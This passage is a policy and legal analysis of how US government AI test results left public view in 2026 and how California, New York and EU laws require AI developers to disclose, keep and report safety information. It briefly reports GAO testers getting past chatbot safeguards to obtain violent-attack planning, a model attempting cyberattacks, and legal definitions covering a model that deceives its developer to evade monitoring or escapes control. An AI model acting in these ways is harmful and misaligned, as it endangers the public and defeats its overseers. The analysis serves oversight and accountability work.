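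They would then need a decision to challenge, preferably in writing, and getting one could be the hardest part. The health agencies were following a public memo, but the order to remove CAISI's announcement in May 2026 is known only from an unnamed source. A lawsuit can bring out more if a judge lets it get that far. The health agencies had to give the court an index of the documents behind their decision, and the file contained almost no reasoning.

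The government would probably offer a better reason than it did in 2025. If the Commerce Department said that the assessment helped criminals misuse the model, many judges would be reluctant to second-guess it. The researcher could answer that the text had been public for months and widely copied, but that would undercut the claim that its removal did any harm. A claim about missing notice partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on whether the reason was good. The researcher would still have to persuade a court that a single test report is "significant", and might win no more than a few weeks' warning before NIST took it down again.

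Plaintiffs would also have to know what was missing. Eleven of the first 212 entries on the doctors' list had no web address, and sorting those out took part of July. A dated list of every CAISI page, with a hash for each, would let plaintiffs tell the court exactly which text to restore and check afterwards that the agency had restored it.

Archived copies and court orders to restore web pages can't recover an evaluation that CAISI finished but never published. Nobody can have relied on a report they have not seen, and a judge has no earlier version of the page to restore.

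## AI evaluations leave public view, 2026

Before 2026, the clearest case of withheld AI test results was a single red-teaming study that NIST never published. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on AI models. The government kept testing frontier models, and by autumn it was planning to bring CAISI's senior staff closer to the President.

### The announcement of 5 May

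In April the White House removed CAISI's director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Chris Fall took over. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* linked the dismissal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

Fall was in charge when CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The agreements let government scientists test models before and after release, in classified environments if necessary, and allowed evaluators from other agencies to take part. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a spokesperson described those with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing". It called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

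By 11 May the Commerce Department's page was gone. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Rozen's request for comment. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* noted that the deletion did not necessarily mean the testing had been cancelled. It also reported that several federal officials had questioned whether the government should have early access to frontier models, since foreign spies might target it. Officials with that concern might have wanted to publicize the arrangement less, but nobody in government has given this as the reason for the deletion.

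Rivalry inside the administration is at least as plausible an explanation. NIST's text described CAISI as the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, and four weeks later President Trump gave an important part of that work to other agencies.

The removal may also have been incomplete. Rozen checked the Commerce Department's address, but NIST had also posted the announcement on its own website, and neither Rozen nor The Next Web reported whether that copy stayed up. The old address redirected to CAISI pages that, according to The Next Web, did not include the details of the agreements. The full text survives in a copy saved on the day of the announcement, and it contained no test results, so the public lost very little information. The removal matters mainly because officials took down an accurate page within a week without explaining why.

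### The June order

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for running standard tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. According to a summary by the law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. Developers who joined would give the government access to the models up to 30 days before their other partners. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

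The Commerce Department was not one of the three agencies. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Classifying a report restricts access to it much more than simply not posting it. Classification gives the government a FOIA exemption that judges rarely override, and an employee who leaks the results may go to prison. Classified records can ordinarily stay secret for up to 25 years, and some for longer, well after people have stopped using the models. The June order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers, so even the company that built a model may have to wait for permission to see its results.

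But the classified process concerns cyber capabilities. According to McDermott, the order did not require secrecy about other kinds of tests, such as whether a model repeats propaganda or helps with biology.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates computer security policy. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the instruction has not become public. Asked about it, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

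By NIST's count, CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations, but it had published only a handful. Most of its results were out of public view before June, because CAISI or its superiors had chosen not to publish them or had promised developers confidentiality. Under the instruction to stop, CAISI could no longer choose to publish. Some accounts exaggerate what the public lost. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credits CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations".

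The reported reason was fear that people would use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic's Mythos was the main example. The company had at first given it only to selected organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. In the same week as the Journal's report, Anthropic released a version with extra safeguards to the public.

The argument for keeping these results from the public is serious. CAISI often tests models whose developers have reduced or removed the safeguards, so its results can show what a model would do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed its protections. A detailed report could tell criminals which model is worth attacking and which tasks it does well. It could also show foreign governments what American testers can detect. Developers share unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the government published weaknesses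 before they could fix them. The timing also made some sense, because the three agencies were about to decide which findings to classify, and nobody can recall a report once people have downloaded it.

These points justify withholding the methods and the most detailed results. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a test took place, its date, the model version and a general rating of the model's safeguards. Security researchers regularly publish at that level of detail while a flaw is still dangerous. If even a summary was too risky to publish, CAISI could have given a sealed copy to an outside custodian for later release.

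A pause to carry out the order also becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts. The 60 days ended on 1 August, and a White House official said the framework was ready by then. In November, the Associated Press still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Senator Budd's letter and the July reports

The first public objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains his letter of 30 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Budd accepted the security concern and praised the NSA's expertise, but he objected to losing the published research, which he said helped outside scientists build better tests and American companies compete. He also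 cited CAISI's published work on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models as research that let businesses avoid unsafe products.

Budd asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which let the White House decide what was possible. Still, his letter makes it hard to treat the dispute as partisan.

NIST still posted CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and CAISI and UK AISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities the same month. The testers found that Kimi K3 tried to develop exploits and carry out cyberattacks, and that its safeguards did not stop it. Since both assessments were published, the instruction either did not cover Chinese models or had exceptions. There is no evidence that Budd's letter led to their release.

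Publishing the Kimi K3 report is hard to reconcile with the security argument. Anyone can download the model, and its developer cannot withdraw or repair the copies. News that its safeguards fail is therefore arguably more useful to a criminal than the same news about an American model that runs on its developer's servers. Officials may have reasoned that criminals would find out for themselves and that businesses needed a warning. That reasoning is sensible, but it also applies to many American models.

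Two other explanations are possible. CAISI depends on American developers for unreleased models and confidential details, but it can test a Chinese model that is free to download without the developer's help. American companies also benefit when CAISI publishes the faults of Chinese models but not their own, which would embarrass them. It is unclear from the public evidence which explanation is right, and they may both be. Whatever the reason, readers get a distorted picture if the government reports the failures of one country's models but not the other's.

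### Representative Khanna's questions

CAISI lost another director in July, when Fall resigned after about three months and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He asked for the "specific justifications" for three reported actions: the removal of Burns and Fall, the deletion of the page about the testing agreements, and the block on CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He set a deadline of 1 September.

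Khanna was more concerned than Budd about CAISI reportedly dropping findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points from its published reports on Chinese models. The security argument hardly applies to these findings, since knowing how a chatbot answers questions about Tiananmen Square doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A more ordinary explanation would be that CAISI had little staff time and put cyber tests first.

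Neither letter could compel an answer. A committee can subpoena documents, but a member of the minority party usually can't do it alone. The letters are still useful because they provide a dated record of what members of Congress understood to have happened, on websites that the executive branch does not control.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The June order was public, but in August the rules for putting its voluntary framework into practice were not. The White House briefed AI companies on 4 August and would not comment on whether it planned to release the text. Semafor noted that companies outside the meeting might have to decide whether to join the framework without knowing its terms.

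Three days later the Protect Democracy Project requested the framework's complete text under FOIA. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) gave the agency the usual 20 working days to respond. The group sued on 1 September, shortly before that period ended. It could sue this early because FOIA sets a separate ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite a request. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the judge to order faster processing.

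*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products, without any law from Congress. The administration's answer is that the review is voluntary, since a company may decline to take part and the order does not require a licence. But developers may not feel free to refuse a review after the administration's decisions earlier in the summer. The Commerce Department had used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer.

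Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names Cairncross's office, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls. It does not name NIST, so even a complete victory would give the public the rules for testing, and perhaps the list of participating companies, but not CAISI's test results. Anyone who wants those results has to send NIST a separate request.

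OSTP had produced 132 pages by 15 September, faster than most FOIA requesters could hope for. Nearly all the text was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes on AI, could learn little from the pages except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, had taken part in the discussions. A release like this still confirms that the records exist and gives the requester something specific to dispute.

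The two sides agreed that month on a schedule for further releases, as Protect Democracy's lead lawyer had expected. In late October, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, The Information reported. The refusal may not have broken the agreement, because agreeing to process records by a certain date does not ordinarily commit an agency to release them.

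The same office had proposed its first FOIA regulations in March. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) affirmed the office's commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records to the public". That language has little legal force against an exemption. The group can challenge the refusal in court, and the judge can read the documents in private before deciding whether the exemptions apply. Litigation is slow, and the administration could replace the framework before the case ends.

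### Closer to the White House

In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the renamed centre, CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce Department official said that six months earlier Lutnick, the Secretary responsible for the centre, had invited the two men to help manage it. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he helped to stop its reports in June.

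The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two former officials who would not give their names as its source for the new reporting arrangement. The claim about publishing is fair for test results on American models, but two reports on Chinese models came out in July, and NIST released draft guidance on measuring uplift for comment later in the year.

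Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political appointees would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre needed money, since Congress gives it $10 million a year and Transformer put its total for 2026 at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year government loan. Access to the White House could also give more weight to the centre's tests, which had only a peripheral role in the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6. But the arrangement is worse for public records, because a NIST scientist who disagrees with a decision to withhold a report now has to take it up with the people who made that decision.

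The plan that Reuters described would probably leave the centre's work under the Federal Records Act, although the move could change which records law applies. This is an inference, because nobody in government has said how the centre would file its work. Papers that stay at NIST are federal records whoever supervises the staff. Papers that move to Cairncross's office or OSTP are probably federal records too. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal* explains how to request the office's records and says that the office does not handle requests for the White House Office, where the President's immediate staff work. OSTP released its 132 pages under FOIA as well.

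But if the President's immediate staff or the National Security Council took over the work, their papers would be presidential records. The papers of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force might be too, if it mainly advises him. FOIA would not cover them while Trump was in office, and the duty to preserve them would come from the Presidential Records Act, which the administration was trying to set aside.

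### The fight over the Presidential Records Act

At the start of April the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. Within days, the watchdog organisation American Oversight (2026) and the American Historical Association, the country's main body of historians, sued. The association warned in its announcement, *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act*, that the public could lose access to hundreds of millions of records. Such an opinion does not repeal the law, but executive branch officials ordinarily follow the department's reading of it unless a court disagrees.

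The government is reviving the older view that a President's papers belong to the President. Presidents before Nixon acted on that view, but the Supreme Court's 1977 decision against Nixon is a serious obstacle to it. The government can try to distinguish that case because Nixon had already left office when Congress acted, whereas the 1978 Act also binds a sitting President. But the Court relied partly on the papers staying within the executive branch, and the 1978 Act also keeps them there.

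On 20 May the federal district court in Washington issued an injunction against the administration's departure from the Act, and the government appealed. In August the historians and American Oversight defended the order alongside CREW and the Freedom of the Press Foundation (American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion*, 2026). Members of Congress, national security veterans and former Archivists of the United States filed briefs supporting them a week later (American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court*, 2026). At the October hearing, the appeals court judges pressed the government's lawyer on where the President's power over his working papers would end (Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*), though tough questions are only a rough guide to how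 judges will rule.

The case will determine which White House AI records still exist in the 2030s. An injunction that enforces the Act can preserve a White House paper on model testing, but the public still has to wait at least five years after the presidency ends to request it. If the government won, a President could destroy the paper or take it home, and the public might have nothing to request. Records at NIST would not be affected, because they fall under a separate law, the Federal Records Act.

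### Two publishers outside the President's control

On 18 November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress, released the results of a safety test of four American AI products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). In the spring, its staff posed as ordinary users and got each product to provide feasible information for planning a violent attack. They checked the results with outside experts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the information was not new, but that the products assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. All four products refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but the testers got past these safeguards with common techniques.

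GAO could publish this five months after CAISI stopped publishing because GAO works for Congress. The President appoints its head but cannot dismiss them. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, requested the test, and GAO did not tell the developers about it beforehand, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO used products that anyone can buy, so it did not need the companies' cooperation or an agreement on what it could publish.

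GAO faced the same danger that reportedly worried the White House, so its public version omits the prompts and the instructions that the products supplied. It also calls the products Platforms A to D, much as the British institute used colours in place of names in 2024. Readers learn that the safeguards of four leading products failed, and they can read each company's reply, but they cannot tell which product did what. This is decent evidence that a government body can publish an alarming result about American models without showing readers how to misuse them, although a finding about a new kind of cyberattack could be harder to summarise safely.

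The companies disputed what the results meant. One classified more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had received harmless answers and another third had been refused. Many of the rest had been steered towards something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the testers had still obtained what they wanted. Both can be true, because a safeguard that works most of the time gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. Anthropic also objected to the comparison between products. The results cannot rank the products, because GAO ran only one test on each and used two different scenarios.

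GAO can't replace CAISI. GAO tested finished products with their safeguards on, while CAISI sees models before release and often without safeguards. All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring, so the findings were partly out of date when they appeared. FOIA does not cover GAO, which has its own procedure for requests, so the full test records may be harder to get than CAISI's. More tests may follow, since FedScoop expects Hassan to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress.

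UK AISI comes closer to doing CAISI's job. It has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and, by Transformer's estimate, almost six times as much money. No American official can order it to withdraw a report, and the American government would have found it awkward to suppress the Kimi K3 assessment because the British had helped write it. But UK AISI belongs to the British government, which could withhold results for its own reasons, and American developers could refuse to give it their models. The American government could also press it to keep findings private as a condition of sharing American research.

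Some of UK AISI's findings about American models reach the public through the developers. Transformer reported in July that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The developer decides how much of each finding to include and holds the original system card.

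## Company safety disclosures become a legal duty, 2025 to 2026

Until January 2026 no American law required an AI developer to publish the results of its safety tests. Developers published system cards because they had promised to, or because their competitors did. Companies made promises to the White House in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, including the level of risk at which they would hold a model back. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to keep some part of the promise by then.

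### What companies removed, rewrote or published late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said it considered the first release experimental and had already tested the model's safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was "not a frontier model". xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card on 20 August. Between those dates, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see the results.

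Google and OpenAI had promised to report on "significant" or "frontier" models but had kept the right to decide which models those were. Both relied on their own definitions, so it was hard for outsiders to show that either had broken its promise.

Some companies also removed old promises from their websites. In February 2025 Google updated its AI principles, deleting a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google left the original 2018 post online and added a note at the top pointing to the new version, so anyone can compare the two texts.

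Anthropic handled a smaller change less well. Around the start of March 2025 it removed a page listing its commitments to the Biden White House, and the Midas Project noticed. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments, that other pages reflected them, and that it would add a section saying so. The removal came weeks after President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. There is no public evidence that an official asked for it or that Anthropic did it to please the new administration, though the timing makes that motive easy to suspect.

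Companies rewrite safety policies more often than they delete them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would publicly announce any such change. OpenAI published a list of the revisions, but Steven Adler, a former employee, pointed out that the list didn't mention that the company had reduced its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Zhu later found similar omissions across the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

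### Who keeps watch

The Midas Project runs two trackers. One grades the Seoul signatories against what they promised, and the other, Watchtower, records changes to companies' online policies. Watchtower is the closest existing equivalent to EDGI's monitoring of environmental websites. It only catches changes on pages it already follows, and it can't recover wording from before it started.

Such projects are often very small. One person, Zach Stein-Perlman, built both AI Lab Watch, which rated companies' safety practices, and a second site that checked the claims in their safety reports. If a founder takes another job, the monitoring may stop, and past findings remain available only as long as somebody pays for the website.

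The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has more institutional support. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The team had changed many of the indicators and added companies, so part of the drop may come from a harder test and a different group. The index is a useful dated record of what each company disclosed, but a company could score well while replacing its system cards every month and keeping none of the old ones online.

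None of these groups can make a company publish anything. Their strongest tool is embarrassment, which works better on some companies than on others.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It does not cover models built with less computing power, even if they are equally capable. Covered developers count as "large" and have more duties if they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

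Each covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report is thin, with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may put all of this in a system card. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

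A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer can leave discrimination, fraud and harm to children out of its report.

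If the law had applied in 2025, Google probably could not have released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card, assuming the model was above the computing threshold. The law makes an exception only for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Whether GPT-4.1 needed a report would have depended on how much computing went into it, which OpenAI has not published, rather than on what OpenAI means by "frontier". The law would still not have covered Google's weapons pledge or Anthropic's page of White House commitments, unless the company had made them part of its safety framework.

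SB 53 is much weaker on keeping documents than on publishing them. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the removed text for five years and describe, as far as secrecy allows, what it removed and why. The law does not require a developer to leave a system card online for any particular time, keep raw test results, or keep superseded frameworks public. Anthropic's portal does not include the three earlier versions of the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, and this is apparently lawful.

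SB 53 now makes it illegal for a large developer to materially change its framework without disclosing the change. Proving a violation takes a copy of the earlier text, but the law does not require anyone to keep one.

The exact wording of a framework can matter because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. If OpenAI clarified the sentence in a later version,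 as it reasonably could, anyone judging the original dispute would need a dated copy of the old one.

Developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That last case doesn't require anyone to be harmed, so it is probably the most likely to produce reports.

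Large developers also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries can cover models that have never been released to the public. The public can't see them, because SB 53 exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from the California Public Records Act, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". The office and the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From January 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so the office may have to leave out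 a lot to keep them anonymous.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that lawmakers passed later. She signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendment brought the Act closer to California's law, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

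Much of the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows SB 53 almost word for word, with the same reports, 30-day rule and five-year period for redacted passages. But it gives developers less time to report an incident. They must do so within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years saying who owns them and whom to contact.

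Fees on large developers cover the office's running costs, so a legislature looking for savings has less reason to close it. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

The amendment removed the parts of the Act that would have helped future researchers most. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the original version required developers to keep records for longer, including audit reports for the life of the model plus five years. It also required them to keep their complete safety protocols, with the dates of any revisions, and enough detail about their tests for someone else to repeat them. Investigators could have asked for these records years later, even if the company had kept them private. MultiState's *New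 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final Act has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections. Developers benefit from having a single set of duties for both states, but New York could have kept the retention rule without making anyone publish a different document.

New York's incident reports are also exempt from its freedom of information law. The exemption for summaries of internal risks cites the wrong section of the Act, apparently because its structure was copied from California's. Someone could try to obtain the summaries on that basis, though a judge would probably treat the citation as a drafting error. The office's first annual report is due in January 2028.

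### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep more records than either state does, but generally requires them to publish less. Its main record-keeping duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current text with the latest changes marked.

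Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and quality-management records available to national authorities for ten years after a system goes on the market. Member states must also decide how those files will remain available if the provider goes bankrupt, which the California and New York laws do not address. Because the ten years start when the system goes on the market, a provider could lawfully discard the files while a hospital is still using the system. Automatic logs of the system's activity have to be kept for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer.

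Article 71 creates a public, machine-readable EU database in which providers register high-risk systems. Entries for policing, migration and border control go in a restricted section. Companies must also register systems that fall in a listed category but that they judge not to be high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, reduced the information they must supply for these systems (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). Article 71 does not require the Commission to keep old entries visible after an update. A provider could therefore replace a description and leave no visible record of the earlier one, unless the Commission designs the database to prevent this.

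Article 72 requires a plan for monitoring the system after its launch. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so the ten-year rule covers it. The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for the plan by February 2026, but after the Omnibus it only has to issue guidance, by September 2027.

Article 73 gives the provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority must notify the Commission immediately, so two public bodies should know about every case. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Without this rule, a developer could replace a faulty model overnight and leave investigators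 nothing to test.

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) lists transparency and public trust among the purposes of incident reporting. But the Article does not require anyone to publish the reports, and the authorities that receive them must follow confidentiality rules.

Most of these duties have not taken effect. The Omnibus moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 18 now applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 formally applied from August 2026, but it probably covers nobody yet because the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although systems for public authorities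 must comply by August 2030.

The most capable chatbots come under separate rules for *general-purpose* models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies can comply by following a code of practice. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that signatories document each model on a standard form, keep it for at least ten years, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that they also send the office a safety report before releasing models with the greatest risks. They have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

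The code's rules on incidents are the most demanding. Signatories must search the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and they must send a causal analysis with their reports (Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)). But the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they obey the Act.

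| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models under the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Must publish | Safety framework, a report with each model, material changes to the framework within 30 days | As in California | An entry in the EU database | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
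| Must keep | Redacted text, 5 years | Redacted text, 5 years | Technical file, 10 years from launch; logs, at least 6 months | Model documentation, at least 10 years; incident papers, at least 5 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority, which notifies the Commission | EU AI Office |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive cases | 2 to 15 days, updates every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
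| What stays secret | Incident reports and internal-risk summaries | As in California | Technical files, incident reports, police and border entries | Full documentation and incident reports |

### Should incident reports be confidential?

People who argue for secrecy usually cite aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such errors, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. It removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot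 reports it within ten days. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

Companies have similar reasons to stay quiet about AI failures. They risk the lawsuits that McGregor warned of, and an honest account of how a model evaded monitoring could help a competitor or a criminal. A company that expects its report to be published will probably keep it short and guarded. Confidential reports can include the details that investigators need, and companies can file them before the problem is fixed.

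The comparison supports California's rules only in part. NASA's system collects voluntary reports, mostly of near misses. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings. California and New York keep company reports secret even when people have died. Both states also make reporting compulsory and fine large developers that fail to report, so they depend less on goodwill than NASA does. Secrecy could still make companies more candid and more willing to report borderline events. But an exemption from public records requests does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own account of an incident, so much of the fear of lawsuits remains.

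NASA also removes identifying details from the reports and releases them in a searchable database, so a pilot in Ohio can read about a near miss in Oregon. An AI developer in California will instead get an anonymized annual summary of its competitors' incidents, which may be too little information to prevent the same accident from happening again.

A confidential incident report is also easy to lose. SB 53 sets no retention period for the reports the Office of Emergency Services receives, so the state's general records rules govern how long it must keep them. The law does not require developers to keep copies, and no outsider has a list of what the office has received. If an official lost or deleted one report, the annual total would be lower by one, and readers could not tell. Readers noticed when the FTC deleted blog posts, and archives had copies, but the public cannot read or archive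 a confidential report.

This supports having a second custodian more than it supports full publication. Article 73 provides one, because both a national authority and the Commission are notified of each incident. The highway safety agency, NHTSA, publishes individual crash reports but lets companies keep three items confidential. AI incident reports could be published the same way after a delay. The case for publication is strongest for fatal accidents, because the families and the press will usually know that something happened anyway.

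### How the laws could be undone

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws could conflict with the order. The order cannot cancel a state law. To block one, the administration has to persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law, or persuade Congress to override it by statute. New York limited its Act to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, which may help it in court.

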